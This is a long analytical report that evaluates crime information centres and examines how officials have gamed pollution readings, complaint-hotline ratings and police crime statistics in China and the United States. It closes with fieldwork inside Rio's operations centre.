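Baltimore copied Chicago's design in 2018, starting with its Eastern and Western police districts. In 2020 the police wanted to double the number of centres. The city council refused, and its president, Brandon Scott, said nobody had given him an analysis of whether the existing ones worked. Homicides in the two districts had risen from 104 in 2017 to 112 in 2019. That rise proves little, since a count of about 100 can easily vary by ten from year to year by chance.

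*The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (Lawrence, Peterson and March, December 2025) evaluated four centres with data from April 2013 to June 2023, using a form of synthetic control that blends many small areas. The effects differed between districts, but recorded crime generally went up, particularly crimes against people and incidents outdoors. The researchers think the centres probably helped police detect and document crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported.

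Recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls if police record a larger share of it, as in the earlier example of thefts. The police figures therefore cannot show whether Baltimore's centres succeeded or failed.

Neither difference-in-differences nor a synthetic control can distinguish better recording of crime from a change in crime itself. Both methods remove influences that the comparison areas share, such as a hot summer. But better recording happens only where there is a centre and begins when the centre opens, so in the data it looks exactly like an effect on crime. A longer data series or a more closely matched synthetic control would not help.

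The same doubt applies to studies with favourable results. The true reductions in Chicago were larger than the RAND estimates if the centres led police to record more robberies, and smaller if commanders under pressure downgraded crimes in those districts. Recording more crimes without a suspect also lowers the clearance rate.

The most reliable outcomes to study are events that police learn about whether or not anyone is watching. These include murders and most shootings that injure someone, because people with gunshot wounds usually go to hospital. The early fall in Chicago shootings is therefore harder to dismiss than a fall in burglaries would be. But murders are too rare for a study to detect a modest effect. In the two Baltimore districts, a centre would have had to cut them by about a quarter for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

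The detection explanation is reasonable for Baltimore because the extra crimes were disproportionately outdoors, where cameras and patrols can see them. But a real rise in street violence would produce the same pattern. A better test would separate incidents that residents reported from incidents that police found, since only the second group should grow if the centre is just improving detection.

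### Tallahassee in 2026

Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida*, evaluated a centre that several police agencies share. They fitted a trend to the months before the centre's soft opening in early 2023, then checked whether the level or slope changed afterwards, but they had no comparison city.

The clearest gains were in vehicle crime and warrant arrests. Vehicle theft had been rising but began to decline, the share of stolen vehicles that police recovered stopped falling, and arrests on outstanding warrants rose. Crimes against people barely changed. Stults and colleagues think this pattern makes sense because the analysts spend most of their time on number plates and database searches. The pattern is some evidence that the centre matters, since a general improvement in policing would probably have affected more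 kinds of crime.

The study is still weak evidence because its method could not distinguish the centre's effect from a fall in car theft across Florida that began at the same time for some other reason. The sheriff's office had also run its own centre since August 2018, during the "before" period, so the study measures what agencies gained by merging their work. That may be less than they would gain from a first centre. The university that carried out the evaluation is also one of the partners that developed the centre.

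The grant behind the project also paid for plate-reading cameras. Stults and colleagues followed small areas from four quarters before a camera was installed to six quarters after. Recorded car thefts rose in the first three months, which the researchers suggest may reflect better detection. Thefts fell about a year after installation, which they interpret as possible deterrence.

If evaluators can attribute a rise to detection and a fall to deterrence, no result would count against the cameras. The detection explanation is also weaker here than in Baltimore, because owners report most car thefts themselves, if only to claim on their insurance. And the police had put the cameras where car theft was already high, so some of the later fall may be a return to usual levels after an unusually bad period, as in Chicago.

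### What the evaluators did not measure

Together, these studies make it likely that centres help some American cities solve modestly more crimes. Nobody has worked out whether the gains are worth the money. According to Arietti, Chicago's rooms and technology cost about $10.6 million, plus $600,000 a year. That annual sum cannot include wages, because it comes to only $7,500 per person for four people in each of 20 centres. Tallahassee's recurring costs, $317,427 in 2023 and an estimated $72,000 in 2024, also exclude salaries, which each agency pays for its own analysts.

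By a rough calculation, wages make up most of the cost of each extra solved case. Arietti's estimates for violent and property crime, taken at face value, imply about 3,500 extra solved cases a year across the 20 districts. If each post costs $100,000 a year and the equipment lasts ten years, Chicago pays about $2,700 per extra case, or under $500 without the wages. The higher price might be worth paying to solve a robbery but not a bicycle theft, and it would rise steeply if each centre needs four people on every shift.

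Much of the daily work also produces no outcome that these studies measure. Tallahassee's analysts reviewed 68,422 plate-reader alerts in 2025 and logged 119 recovered stolen vehicles, or one for every 575 reviews. Many alerts concern wanted people or other matters, so this ratio is not an error rate. But analysts have to look at each alert, and the studies did not estimate what else they could have done with the time.

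Clearance rates also leave out some benefits, such as cases that officers resolve with a warning instead of an arrest. James Timpson, who works with young people at risk of violence in Baltimore, told The Trace that officers at the centres sometimes warned him about one of his clients when they could easily have made an arrest. He believes that this information saved lives.

The results include little about misuse. Kapustin and colleagues come closest, since they checked arrests, stops and uses of force, but crime figures would not show an officer looking up a former partner's car. The evaluators also did not count the drivers whom police stopped because of a false alert. These designs could therefore show that a centre solves more crimes without detecting that it is abused every week.

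The evaluated centres are also a small and probably unusual group. Arietti cites a count of 143 real-time crime centres in the United States, and a survey of 44 police agencies with centres in which fewer than half had documented any impact. Departments that expect good results may be more likely to let researchers in. All the evaluations took place in American cities, and the most striking result concerns gun violence. That result is a poor guide to an Indian centre that mostly tracks rubbish trucks and streetlights, or to Hangzhou's traffic platform.

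## Pollution readings and complaint hotlines checked against independent measures

Evaluators of crime centres could not separate a change in crime from a change in recording, because only the police count most crimes. Air pollution can be checked independently, because satellites can measure how much sunlight the particles in the air block. A local environment bureau can alter the reading at its own station but not the satellite's, so researchers can estimate how much of a reported improvement is real, which was not possible in the worked model of gaming.

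Satellites are a crude check on reported pollution. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a satellite measure for the United States that is taken once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and covers the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres across. It can show that the reported figures changed when the air did not, but not who was responsible.

### Too many days just under the limit

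From 2001 to 2010 China's main cities reported their own air quality, and the central government graded them on "blue-sky days", when the pollution index was below 100. In the second half of the decade a city could earn 20 points if more than 85% of its days qualified and none if fewer than 30% did. Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Across 113 cities over the decade, blue-sky days averaged 84.6% of the total.

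For *Effortless Perfection* (2013), Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for those cities. Wind and rain make pollution vary in ways that no city can control exactly, so days slightly below the limit should be about as common as days slightly above it. If a bureau regularly turns a 102 into a 99, there will be too many days just below the limit and too few just above. The researchers looked for this sudden drop in the number of days using measured concentrations of PM10, which are particles up to ten micrometres across. They did not use the index because its formula changes slope at certain points, which can produce a false jump from unaltered data.

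A suspicious drop appeared in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested, when only five or six would be expected by chance. The 61 included Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, but not Shanghai. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide showed no such pattern, which is consistent with the cities' incentives, since those two gases rarely decided whether a day counted as blue.

Some cities met their targets by closing factories for a few days, which actually reduces pollution. Closures would produce a cluster of days somewhere below the limit, but probably not a sudden drop in the number of days exactly at it. The test, which looks for that drop, misses any city that subtracted the same amount every day. It is therefore decent evidence that many cities altered figures, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

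### Sending the readings straight to the capital

Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected city stations to a national network that published their readings every hour. Until then, local bureaus had submitted the data without outside checks, so they could leave out the dirtiest hours or report lower numbers. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so automation mainly removed the bureaus' chance to edit the readings.

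Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, identified the exact dates on which 123 cities, with 654 stations, switched to automated monitoring. They compared readings just before and just after the switch, a method called regression discontinuity, which assumes that a city's actual pollution does not change sharply on the day the new system starts. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, while the satellite measure did not jump.

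The size of the jump is less certain than its existence. Many cities automated on 1 January, in the dirtiest season, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for winter. They also found that cities that automated at the start of 2013 reported pollution roughly 24% to 32% higher over the following year than similar cities that had not yet automated. That is probably the safer estimate, and it implies that the old reports left out around a quarter of the pollution. A new rule also required more hours of data for each daily average, but the researchers found that it could not have produced the jump.

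The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Among the 74 with continuous data, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. In the earlier model's terms, g varied a great deal between officials, so ranking cities by their own reports would have been misleading.

Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and dirtier cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer ones. The studies cover different periods and use different methods. Ghanem and Zhang's earlier test detects only falsification at the blue-sky limit, so a poor, very dirty city that cut every reading by a third could pass it. Its score reflects how confident one can be that a city manipulated its data, and is a poor measure of how much. The later study by Greenstone and colleagues is therefore the better guide to which cities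 cheated most.

False readings also affected residents. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. News coverage of smog increased at the same time, so the researchers do not attribute all of the increase to the corrected figures.

### Cotton in the sampler

Automated monitoring stations could still be cheated at the air intake. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises a criminal judgment from Xi'an, in north-west China. In February 2016 a national monitoring station in the city's Chang'an district moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get a key and memorise the password. He and his staff then stuffed cotton into the samplers, which restricted the airflow.

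The court papers list 28 acts of tampering in February and early March, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). Li testified that the director of the district's environment bureau had told him to do whatever it took to lower the readings. The director argued that he had merely acquiesced. Two staff members also deleted surveillance footage.

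The tampering was visible in the readings. On the evening of 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell 41% in three hours, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose 14%. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during a routine audit. In Yanliang, another Xi'an district, a station where officials had used the same method showed 15 micrograms of fine particles when other sites there were reporting more than four times as much. Seven people received prison sentences of 15 to 22 months. By then the false readings had gone into the ministry's ranking of 74 cities.

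Comparing neighbouring stations worked here because the tampering was clumsy. A city that lowered the readings at all its stations by a tenth would be much harder to catch this way, and only a measure from outside the city could expose it.

### Contracts for the monitoring firms

In 2016 the central government transferred the operation of nearly 1,500 pollution-monitoring stations from local bureaus to six private firms. Each firm served cities scattered across several provinces, and the ministry paid its costs, so that no mayor would be its employer. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) finds that the chance that a city had given its assigned firm some other public contract then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

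After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell while the satellite measure stayed flat. Inspectors also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities with these contracts.

Yang (2026), in the conference comments *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, offers more innocent explanations. Cities also have local stations to maintain, and hiring the firm already in town may be cheaper. The contracts were small compared with what a firm would lose if the ministry caught it. And if a city moved dirty businesses a few kilometres away from a station, the station's reading would really fall, while a satellite average over ten kilometres might barely change.

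Some evidence supports Yang's last objection. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that after automation, pollution next to the monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. Officials did clean the air, but mostly near the monitors. Rivers in China show the same pattern. A water station can detect only pollution from upstream, and local officials regulated firms just upstream of a station more strictly than firms just downstream, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift of effort toward what is measured.

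The increase in contracts is convincing, but collusion is only one possible reason for the fall in readings. Collusion did happen in at least one city, Linfen, where in 2018 people blocked the intakes, sprayed water on the sensors and blew air at them with electric fans, which cut the readings by 30% to 50%. Yang reports that police detained 16 people, including environment officials and staff of the private monitoring firm. Yang still thinks the reform helped, because tampering, which used to be free for a city, now cost it a real contract.

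### Firms that measure their own smoke

Governments also require companies to monitor themselves. Chinese coal power plants have sensors in their chimneys that measure sulphur dioxide concentrations, and since the end of 2013 the plants have had to upload the readings every hour. In July 2014 the legal limit for existing plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in crowded, badly polluted "key regions".

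In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) checked the chimney readings of plants in four provinces against satellite measurements. Satellite measurements cannot separate the emissions of neighbouring chimneys, so for this test they used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

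| Plants | Reported change at the chimney | Change in the satellite measure |
|---|---|---|
| All isolated plants | −36.8% | −18.3% |
| Less strict regions | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions | −51% | about zero |

These are logarithmic changes, so the 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%. The satellite figure should be smaller even if every plant reports honestly, because it includes sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby. A ratio of about two thirds, as in the less strict regions, is therefore not suspicious. In the key regions, plants reported a large fall that did not appear in the satellite data, although the isolated plants there had about the same share of local capacity as those in the less strict regions.

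Karplus and colleagues suggest that the strict limit may have led some managers to falsify or omit readings, as MIT Technology Review's *Smog patrol* notes. They did not catch anyone doing so, and their comparison rests on a small number of plants. In the chimney data, plants in the key regions at first met the new limit in only about half of the hours they reported, so any managers who were cheating did not hide every violation.

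More direct evidence of falsification by firms comes from inspectors in northern China, who found a cottage industry of consultants specialising in faking emissions data, according to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, called fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem and announced a new campaign against it, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

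In a case that involved no sensor, inspectors visited a testing firm in Shenzhen on 24 April 2026 and found three reports that gave moisture readings although the firm had taken no samples, according to an order from the Pingshan branch of Shenzhen's environment bureau (2026). In March 2026, China's top court and prosecutors revised the criminal rules on tampering with automatic monitors. The new text makes clear that individuals as well as companies can be guilty, and it adds particles and other pollutants to the list of pollutants covered, as the news site Huanqiu (2026) explains. A run of cases and campaigns can come from more fraud or from more inspection, and official announcements do not show which.

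### Days when the monitors are off

Accurate pollution readings can still mislead. Many stations in the United States collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch by hand, so they sample only one day in six to save money. According to Zou, daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site, against $21,000 for one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the sampling calendar in advance.

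Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days of their six-day cycle. Nothing in nature follows a six-day cycle, so any regular difference probably comes from people who know the monitoring schedule. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when the county had recently been close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had been good. The gap disappeared when a station closed, and there was none around stations that sampled every day.

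A gap of 1.6% makes little difference, but a gap of 7% can bring a county under the legal pollution limit. If ground-level pollution moves in proportion to the satellite measure, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms would record about 14.6, below the limit of 15 in force at the time. This can spare companies costly controls and local governments federal penalties. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

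The EPA Office of Inspector General repeated this analysis for 2014 to 2020 in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). At stations that sample one day in three, pollution was about 9% higher on days when they were off. The result for one-day-in-six stations was inconclusive, so the inspectors did not confirm Zou's main finding, though they found the same pattern at the one-in-three stations. Among stations that do not sample daily, 36% had significantly worse air on their days off, compared with 4% of daily stations. Correcting for the difference would push about 30 of the 173 suspicious stations over the legal limit.

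Pollution was about 4% higher when stations that sample every day were out of service. These stations have no scheduled days off, and the state and local agencies that run them decide when to do maintenance. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert, and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. Some of this could have innocent causes, such as heavy smoke clogging the equipment. The inspector general found no proof of malice at any particular station.

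The EPA agreed to stop publishing the calendar, to give it only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to screen stations regularly against other measurements. Restricting the calendar should make it harder for factories to time their pollution around monitoring days. The screening is more useful, because restricting the calendar does not stop an agency from timing its own warnings or repairs.

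Live data can also make measurements easier to game. In 2017 Texas gave a company air-monitor readings every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access and withdrew it after a similar allegation. A city that publishes a live dashboard should consider who else can see the data and whether they can act on it before the reading is final.

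### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Governments also judge officials on figures from complaint hotlines, but satellites cannot check these figures. Residents of Beijing call 12345 about problems such as heating, rubbish and noise. The hotline passes each complaint to the office responsible, often the subdistrict, the lowest tier of city government. Later the hotline asks the caller whether anyone got in touch, whether the problem is solved and whether they are satisfied. The city turns these answers into response, resolution and satisfaction rates, and ranks its subdistricts on them.

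The official resolution rate has risen from 53% to about 97%. Part of that rise is probably real, because an office whose superiors see its rank has a strong reason to return calls and fix broken lights. But 97% is surprisingly high for complaints this varied, since subdistrict staff cannot easily make a bankrupt developer finish a block of flats or persuade a neighbour to stop playing the piano.

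Officials can also raise the rate by asking for a good rating before the hotline calls back, since they have to contact the person who complained. A caller who depends on the same office for permits or benefits may find it hard to refuse. Officials can also try to change which complaints count. If an office solves 53 complaints out of 100 and persuades the city to strike out 45 of the others as unreasonable, its resolution rate rises from 53% to 96% (53 out of 55) without any more problems being solved. The published rates don't show how often either of these things happens.

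The Beijing government hosts several of the favourable studies of the hotline. That does not make them wrong, but a city has little reason to host critical studies, so the collection is a poor guide to what researchers in general would find. In any study that measures success by the hotline's own ratings, the officials being assessed can also influence the figures, as they could with Chinese air data before 2012.

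Comparing neighbours, which exposed the cotton in Xi'an, would not work either. Two nearby stations should roughly agree because air drifts between districts, but neighbouring subdistricts need not have equally satisfied residents. A satisfaction rate of 97% beside one of 80% could mean better service or more persistent phone calls.

The resolution rate would be fairly easy to check. The city could send inspectors from outside the subdistrict, without warning, to a random sample of closed complaints to see whether the problems were fixed. India's deduction of marks for reopened complaints is a weaker version of this check. Satisfaction is harder to check because only the caller knows the answer. Independent surveyors could ask callers the same question as the official follow-up and promise not to give their names to the subdistrict. If many more callers told the surveyors they were dissatisfied,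 the difference would be a rough estimate of how much pressure they had felt in the official follow-up.

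## Surveys, testimony and inspections on police crime figures

Satellites exposed false pollution readings, but no instrument counts burglaries independently of the police. People who doubt a force's figures have therefore questioned the officers who produce them and inspected the systems those officers use. Most of this evidence comes from New York, where CompStat began, and from Washington, D.C., where the police adopted parts of it in 2002.

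### From a phone call to a published figure

*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) describes how Washington's crime figures are produced. A patrol officer goes to the scene, then writes up the incident in Mark43, a commercial records system, choosing an offence and describing what happened. A sergeant or lieutenant checks that the report is complete and the offence correct. Once a supervisor approves the report, it feeds the public crime map and the daily figures.

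Those public figures cover only nine categories of offence, and each incident counts once, under its most serious offence. The choice between two similar offences can therefore determine whether a crime appears in the figures. If a man fires at somebody and misses, an officer might record an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is one of the nine, or endangerment with a firearm, which is not.

| Stage | How the count can change | What an auditor could check later |
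|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Someone logs several calls as one event | The separate calls |
| At the scene | The officer, or a superior on the phone, picks a lesser offence | The officer's description of what happened |
| Supervisor's review | The supervisor sends the report back for a different offence | The rejection note, if the supervisor wrote one |
| After approval | Someone with editing rights changes the offence | The system's log of edits |

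In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under one number, thinking they were about the same event. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together. Staff told the inspectors that such mix-ups are uncommon.

Two crime counts can also differ without anyone falsifying them. For 2025, the city's map showed 126 homicides and the FBI's database showed 116, and both are correct under their own rules. The FBI counts victims, uses the date of the crime and adds incidents that other agencies recorded, while the city counts incidents and uses the date of the report. The FBI's database also covers dozens more offences, so a downgraded crime may still appear there as a lesser offence. But the database is only a partial check, because the department's share of the data comes from the same officers'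 reports.

### Retired officers in New York

The criminologists John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers of the force. Of the 309 respondents who had served under CompStat, 160 knew of changes to crime reports. More than three quarters of those 160, or about two in five of the 309, called some of the changes unethical.

The retired senior officers were good witnesses to the pressure because they had been the ones who had to explain their figures at the meetings. Retirement also freed them to talk, though some were describing events from years before. Eterno and Silverman later surveyed 1,770 retirees of all ranks, including those that take victims' reports. Hundreds of retired officers said they knew of at least three cases in which the force's leaders had rewritten a report, according to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news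 site.

The surveys did not measure how often this happened, and the share of officers who knew about it is a poor guide to the rate. Suppose an officer saw 500 reports over a career. If someone had altered one report in a thousand, the officer would have about a 39% chance of having seen an altered one. If someone had altered one in a hundred, the chance would be over 99%. About half of the senior officers knew of changes, and most of them had probably seen far more than 500 reports, so their answers are compatible with a very low rate of alteration. The rate could also be high, because officers don't notice every alteration.

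Much of the knowledge may also be second-hand. If ten retired captains had all heard about the same precinct, the survey would count ten people who knew of altered reports, though only one commander had cheated. A captain who downgraded hundreds of thefts and told nobody would not show up at all.

Other records confirm that crime in New York fell. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with health department records of killings and insurers' records of stolen cars, and found falls of a similar size. The surveys therefore do not show that the police invented the decline. It is unclear how much of the decline CompStat caused, because crime also fell in cities that did not have the system.

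The Free Beacon, citing Reuters, notes that the force admitted in 2012 that at least one precinct had systematically underreported crime. After whistleblowers came forward, the force commissioned an outside review, and the reviewers recommended stronger internal checks in 2013.

### Two readings of eight interviews in Washington

In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of Washington's police, claiming that crime was rising and that officials had falsified the figures. City officials replied that crime had been falling since 2023. The federal prosecutor's office for the city and the House Oversight Committee opened investigations. The committee interviewed eight police commanders, seven of them in charge of districts and one suspended. Its Republican and Democratic staff then published opposite accounts of the interviews.

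The House Oversight Committee majority staff published *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) on 14 December, six days after the police chief, Pamela Smith, announced her resignation. The staff alleged that she had pressed commanders to lower the figures in the nine published crime categories by any means. Commanders met her in person twice a week and by video three more times. They also had to tell their superiors about any crime that would affect the public figures before anyone entered its classification, a requirement commanders said was new.

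One witness, whom the staff call Commander A, described reporting a shooting that hit nobody to a superior as an assault with a dangerous weapon. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was endangerment with a firearm, and that became the classification. Commander B described break-ins that officers had written up as unlawful entry and theft. In one example, a resident came home to find the door open and the television gone. If the theft still went into the figures, the total would not change, but the district would report one fewer burglary.

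The majority staff wrote that commanders had received such instructions many times, but the specific instruction they quote was reported by Commander A, and most of the testimony they cite about reclassification comes from Commanders A and B. Evidence of fear comes from more of the commanders. After a spree of 13 robberies, Commander E felt accused of committing them. Commander D agreed that officers feared a transfer if their numbers went up.

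Five days later the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) used the same interviews to argue that nobody had ordered any manipulation. All eight commanders, including A, said that crime had fallen since 2023. Commander D reported no pressure to downgrade crimes, and F answered "no" when asked about indirect pressure to use the new lesser offences. Four of the eight thought the daily figures gave a fair picture. Commander B said that hiding crimes would be self-defeating, because the chief would send officers to other districts. That gives commanders an incentive to be accurate, although they would have to answer to the chief for high figures sooner than they would lose officers because of low ones.

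The Democratic staff also overstated their case. They wrote that the commanders consistently denied feeling pressure to choose lesser offences, but the majority staff quote Commander A describing constant pressure to do so. The committee had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats published, so outsiders could not judge which side had quoted more fairly.

Their most useful disagreement is about gunfire that hits nobody. The city council had only recently created the offence of endangerment with a firearm. The majority staff treat it as a way to hide shootings that would once have been recorded as assaults with a dangerous weapon. Commander D believed that most such cases would previously have been "unlawful discharge", a lesser offence that was never in the public figures. If D is right, the new offence meant that officers recorded these shootings as a more serious crime, but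 it did not change the published total. Counting how officers classified similar shootings before the law changed could settle this, but neither staff did so.

The federal prosecutors had more evidence, with thousands of police reports and more than 50 witnesses. The Democratic staff cite a leaked draft of their findings, dated 10 December, in which the prosecutors identified only six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also identified ten cases classified as aggravated assault that should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. These small counts cover only two kinds of offence, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many reports of each kind the prosecutors read.

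The same draft's overall conclusion was much less favourable to the police. According to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, the prosecutors thought that the city's figures were likely inaccurate, that staff had deliberately downgraded some crimes, and that the main cause was fear of Smith. Witnesses also told them that downgrading had gone on for years before her time. The prosecutors brought no charges, and Smith has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics.

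### The internal investigation and the inspector general

The prosecutors referred the matter to the police department, whose investigators finished a 554-page report in spring 2026. The report led to termination notices for 13 officers. The department has kept it confidential, and the committee's chairman subpoenaed it in May, according to Axios' *Comer subpoenas D.C. police for crime data manipulation report* (2026). The news site NOTUS obtained a copy, and its *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* describes accusations that some officials pressed officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and that others improperly edited reports. The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

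This is the strongest evidence of deliberate downgrading in Washington because it ties particular officials to particular reports, and it gives a first idea of the scale. The Washington Times (2026) reports that officials reclassified hundreds of crimes, some changing dozens of reports and others hundreds. The city publishes roughly 30,000 crimes a year, so several hundred altered reports would barely change the citywide total but could greatly change one district's burglary figures. The officers can still contest the accusations. Newsday (2026) reports that 11 were on leave and two had left by late July.

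In December, Mayor Muriel Bowser had asked the city's inspector general to look into the allegations. The inspectors examined whether the department could have caught false or mistaken reports, rather than repeating the other investigations. They reviewed records from 2015 to 2025, rode with patrol officers and held 30 voluntary interviews. In July 2026 they described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls.

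Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol hierarchy compared each offence with the officer's description and could send reports back. The department closed the unit and did not replace it, although two of its written procedures still assigned the unit duties in 2026. The Mark43 system let officers submit reports with the description left blank. It also let some users change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or any notice to the officer who wrote it. The system logged these edits, but no unit routinely read the log. In the terms of the earlier model, falsifying took little effort, and managers could not tell who was doing it.

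The inspectors examined a sample of 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025. Supervisors rejected 66 of them (about 62%) because the description or other required information was missing or inadequate, and gave no reason for rejecting 13 (about 12%). These percentages are not error rates for the city's crime statistics. The sample contains only rejected reports, so it cannot show how many bad ones supervisors missed, and the inspectors did not set out to test whether past figures were accurate.

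For the same reason, it means little that they reported no fraud. They were not investigating individual cases, and some interviewees said supervisors had steered classifications to fit the trend they wanted. Staff also had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously.

The inspectors made five recommendations:

- set up a permanent, independent unit to review crime reports;
- control and document who can change records in Mark43;
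- update the written rules on classification;
- audit the accuracy of crime reporting regularly;
- check every year that policies are still current.

The department agreed to all five, except for one detail. It is creating an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics under the chief's executive office. This should protect reviewers from a district commander who wants lower monthly crime figures, but it gives them much less protection from a chief who wants the same, as the House majority staff alleged had happened. The department also wanted Mark43 to provide stronger approval steps and notifications, but the supplier had no quick solution. The police restricted some users' permissions in April and were still waiting for Mark43's final recommendations in July.

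The new unit should be fully running by the start of 2027, and recorded crime may then rise simply because reviewers send back more downgraded reports. Evaluators suspected that better recording had a similar effect in Baltimore. Readers of Washington's 2027 figures will need to know when the reviews began.

### Measuring the scale

Witnesses can establish that officers felt pressure and explain how a classification changes. The eight commanders could do both even while disagreeing about whether anyone had cheated, but witnesses cannot establish a percentage they never counted.

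In 2015 Los Angeles police acknowledged misclassifying some 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences from 2005 to 2012, which lowered the violent crime rate by 7%, according to the Los Angeles Times as relayed by the Free Beacon. The effect of such an error on the apparent trend depends on when it started. If police understate crime by 7% every year, a true fall of 20% still appears as 20%. But if they start halfway through the period, the same fall appears as nearly 26%, because the published figure drops from 100 to about 74 while true crime drops from 100 to 80.

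A random audit could measure this cheaply. Outside readers would take 1,000 approved reports and choose an offence for each from the officer's description alone, without knowing which offence the police had chosen. If they found 50 that the police had recorded as too minor an offence, the error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. The audit would fail where the description is blank or where the officer slanted it to fit the lesser offence, so it matters that Mark43 allows empty fields.

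An audit of reports also cannot find a crime that nobody wrote up. To find such crimes, the inspectors wanted the new unit to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, but the department refused this part. It argued that operators do not classify calls under the criminal code, and that an officer at the scene will naturally reach a different view from someone on the phone. That is a good reason not to treat each mismatch as an error, but it hardly justifies ignoring the totals. If 100 calls about break-ins usually lead to 60 burglary reports, and in one district the number drops to 30 after a new commander arrives, someone should read the files.

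Campbell objected in the 1970s that police could hide complaints because no independent record of them existed. In Washington, a separate agency keeps such a record. Inspectors in England and Wales used similar records in 2014 to check more than 10,000 reports of crime from the public against what the police had recorded. They estimated that forces had failed to record about one crime in five.

Some victims never call the police, and only a survey of residents can find them. In England and Wales, police-recorded crime had been falling faster than crime reported to the national victim survey, an early sign of trouble with the police figures. A single city would struggle to make this comparison. If 2% of households suffer a burglary each year, a survey of 2,000 households will find about 40, and chance alone could easily make that 28 or 52. Measuring the burglary rate to within 7%, the size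 of the Los Angeles error, would require interviewing about 40,000 households.

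## Fieldwork inside control rooms and dashboard projects

A few researchers have tried to find out whether operators in command centres were looking at their screens, and how the city decided what to put on them, by visiting the rooms, sitting in on design meetings and interviewing the people involved. Random audits can find police reports that name the wrong offence, and victim surveys can find crimes that never reached the police, but neither method can answer these questions.

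### A working day in Rio

In April and May 2014 Luque-Ayala and Marvin visited Rio's operations centre and interviewed its directors, along with people from the public and private organisations that helped design and run it. They also studied the television broadcasts made there. They did not set out to learn what residents thought.

Staff from 32 municipal agencies and 12 private concession holders, including the bus companies and the electricity supplier, share the building, but each agency keeps its own control room, software and emergency procedures. A common map shows rubbish trucks, power cuts and municipal guards. Three times a day, the agencies also meet for 15 minutes to report their incidents and what they are doing about them. "Nothing substitutes direct physical contact," the head of civil defence told the researchers. The centre also employs coordinators, many of them from airports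 and airlines, who chase agencies that respond slowly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from putting people in one building, and Chicago police said the same about the meetings around their crime centres.

The staff mostly watch traffic. The transport department has more people in the room than any other agency, and its cameras create most of the work. The centre does not cover Rio's troubled sewers or the new cable cars in some of the favelas, the city's poor informal settlements. A blocked sewer would probably appear on the wall only after it had flooded the street above and stopped traffic.

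The city also gives journalists a balcony with 14 desks overlooking the control room, where they can switch between the city's cameras and rain gauges themselves. On weekday mornings Globo, Brazil's largest television network, broadcasts four-minute segments in which officials, with the screens behind them, explain what they are doing about a jam or a strike. The directors call this transparency, and it does help commuters. But a viewer who sees the city only through traffic cameras has little reason to ask about sewers. Luque-Ayala and Marvin also think the view from above creates an illusion of total control.

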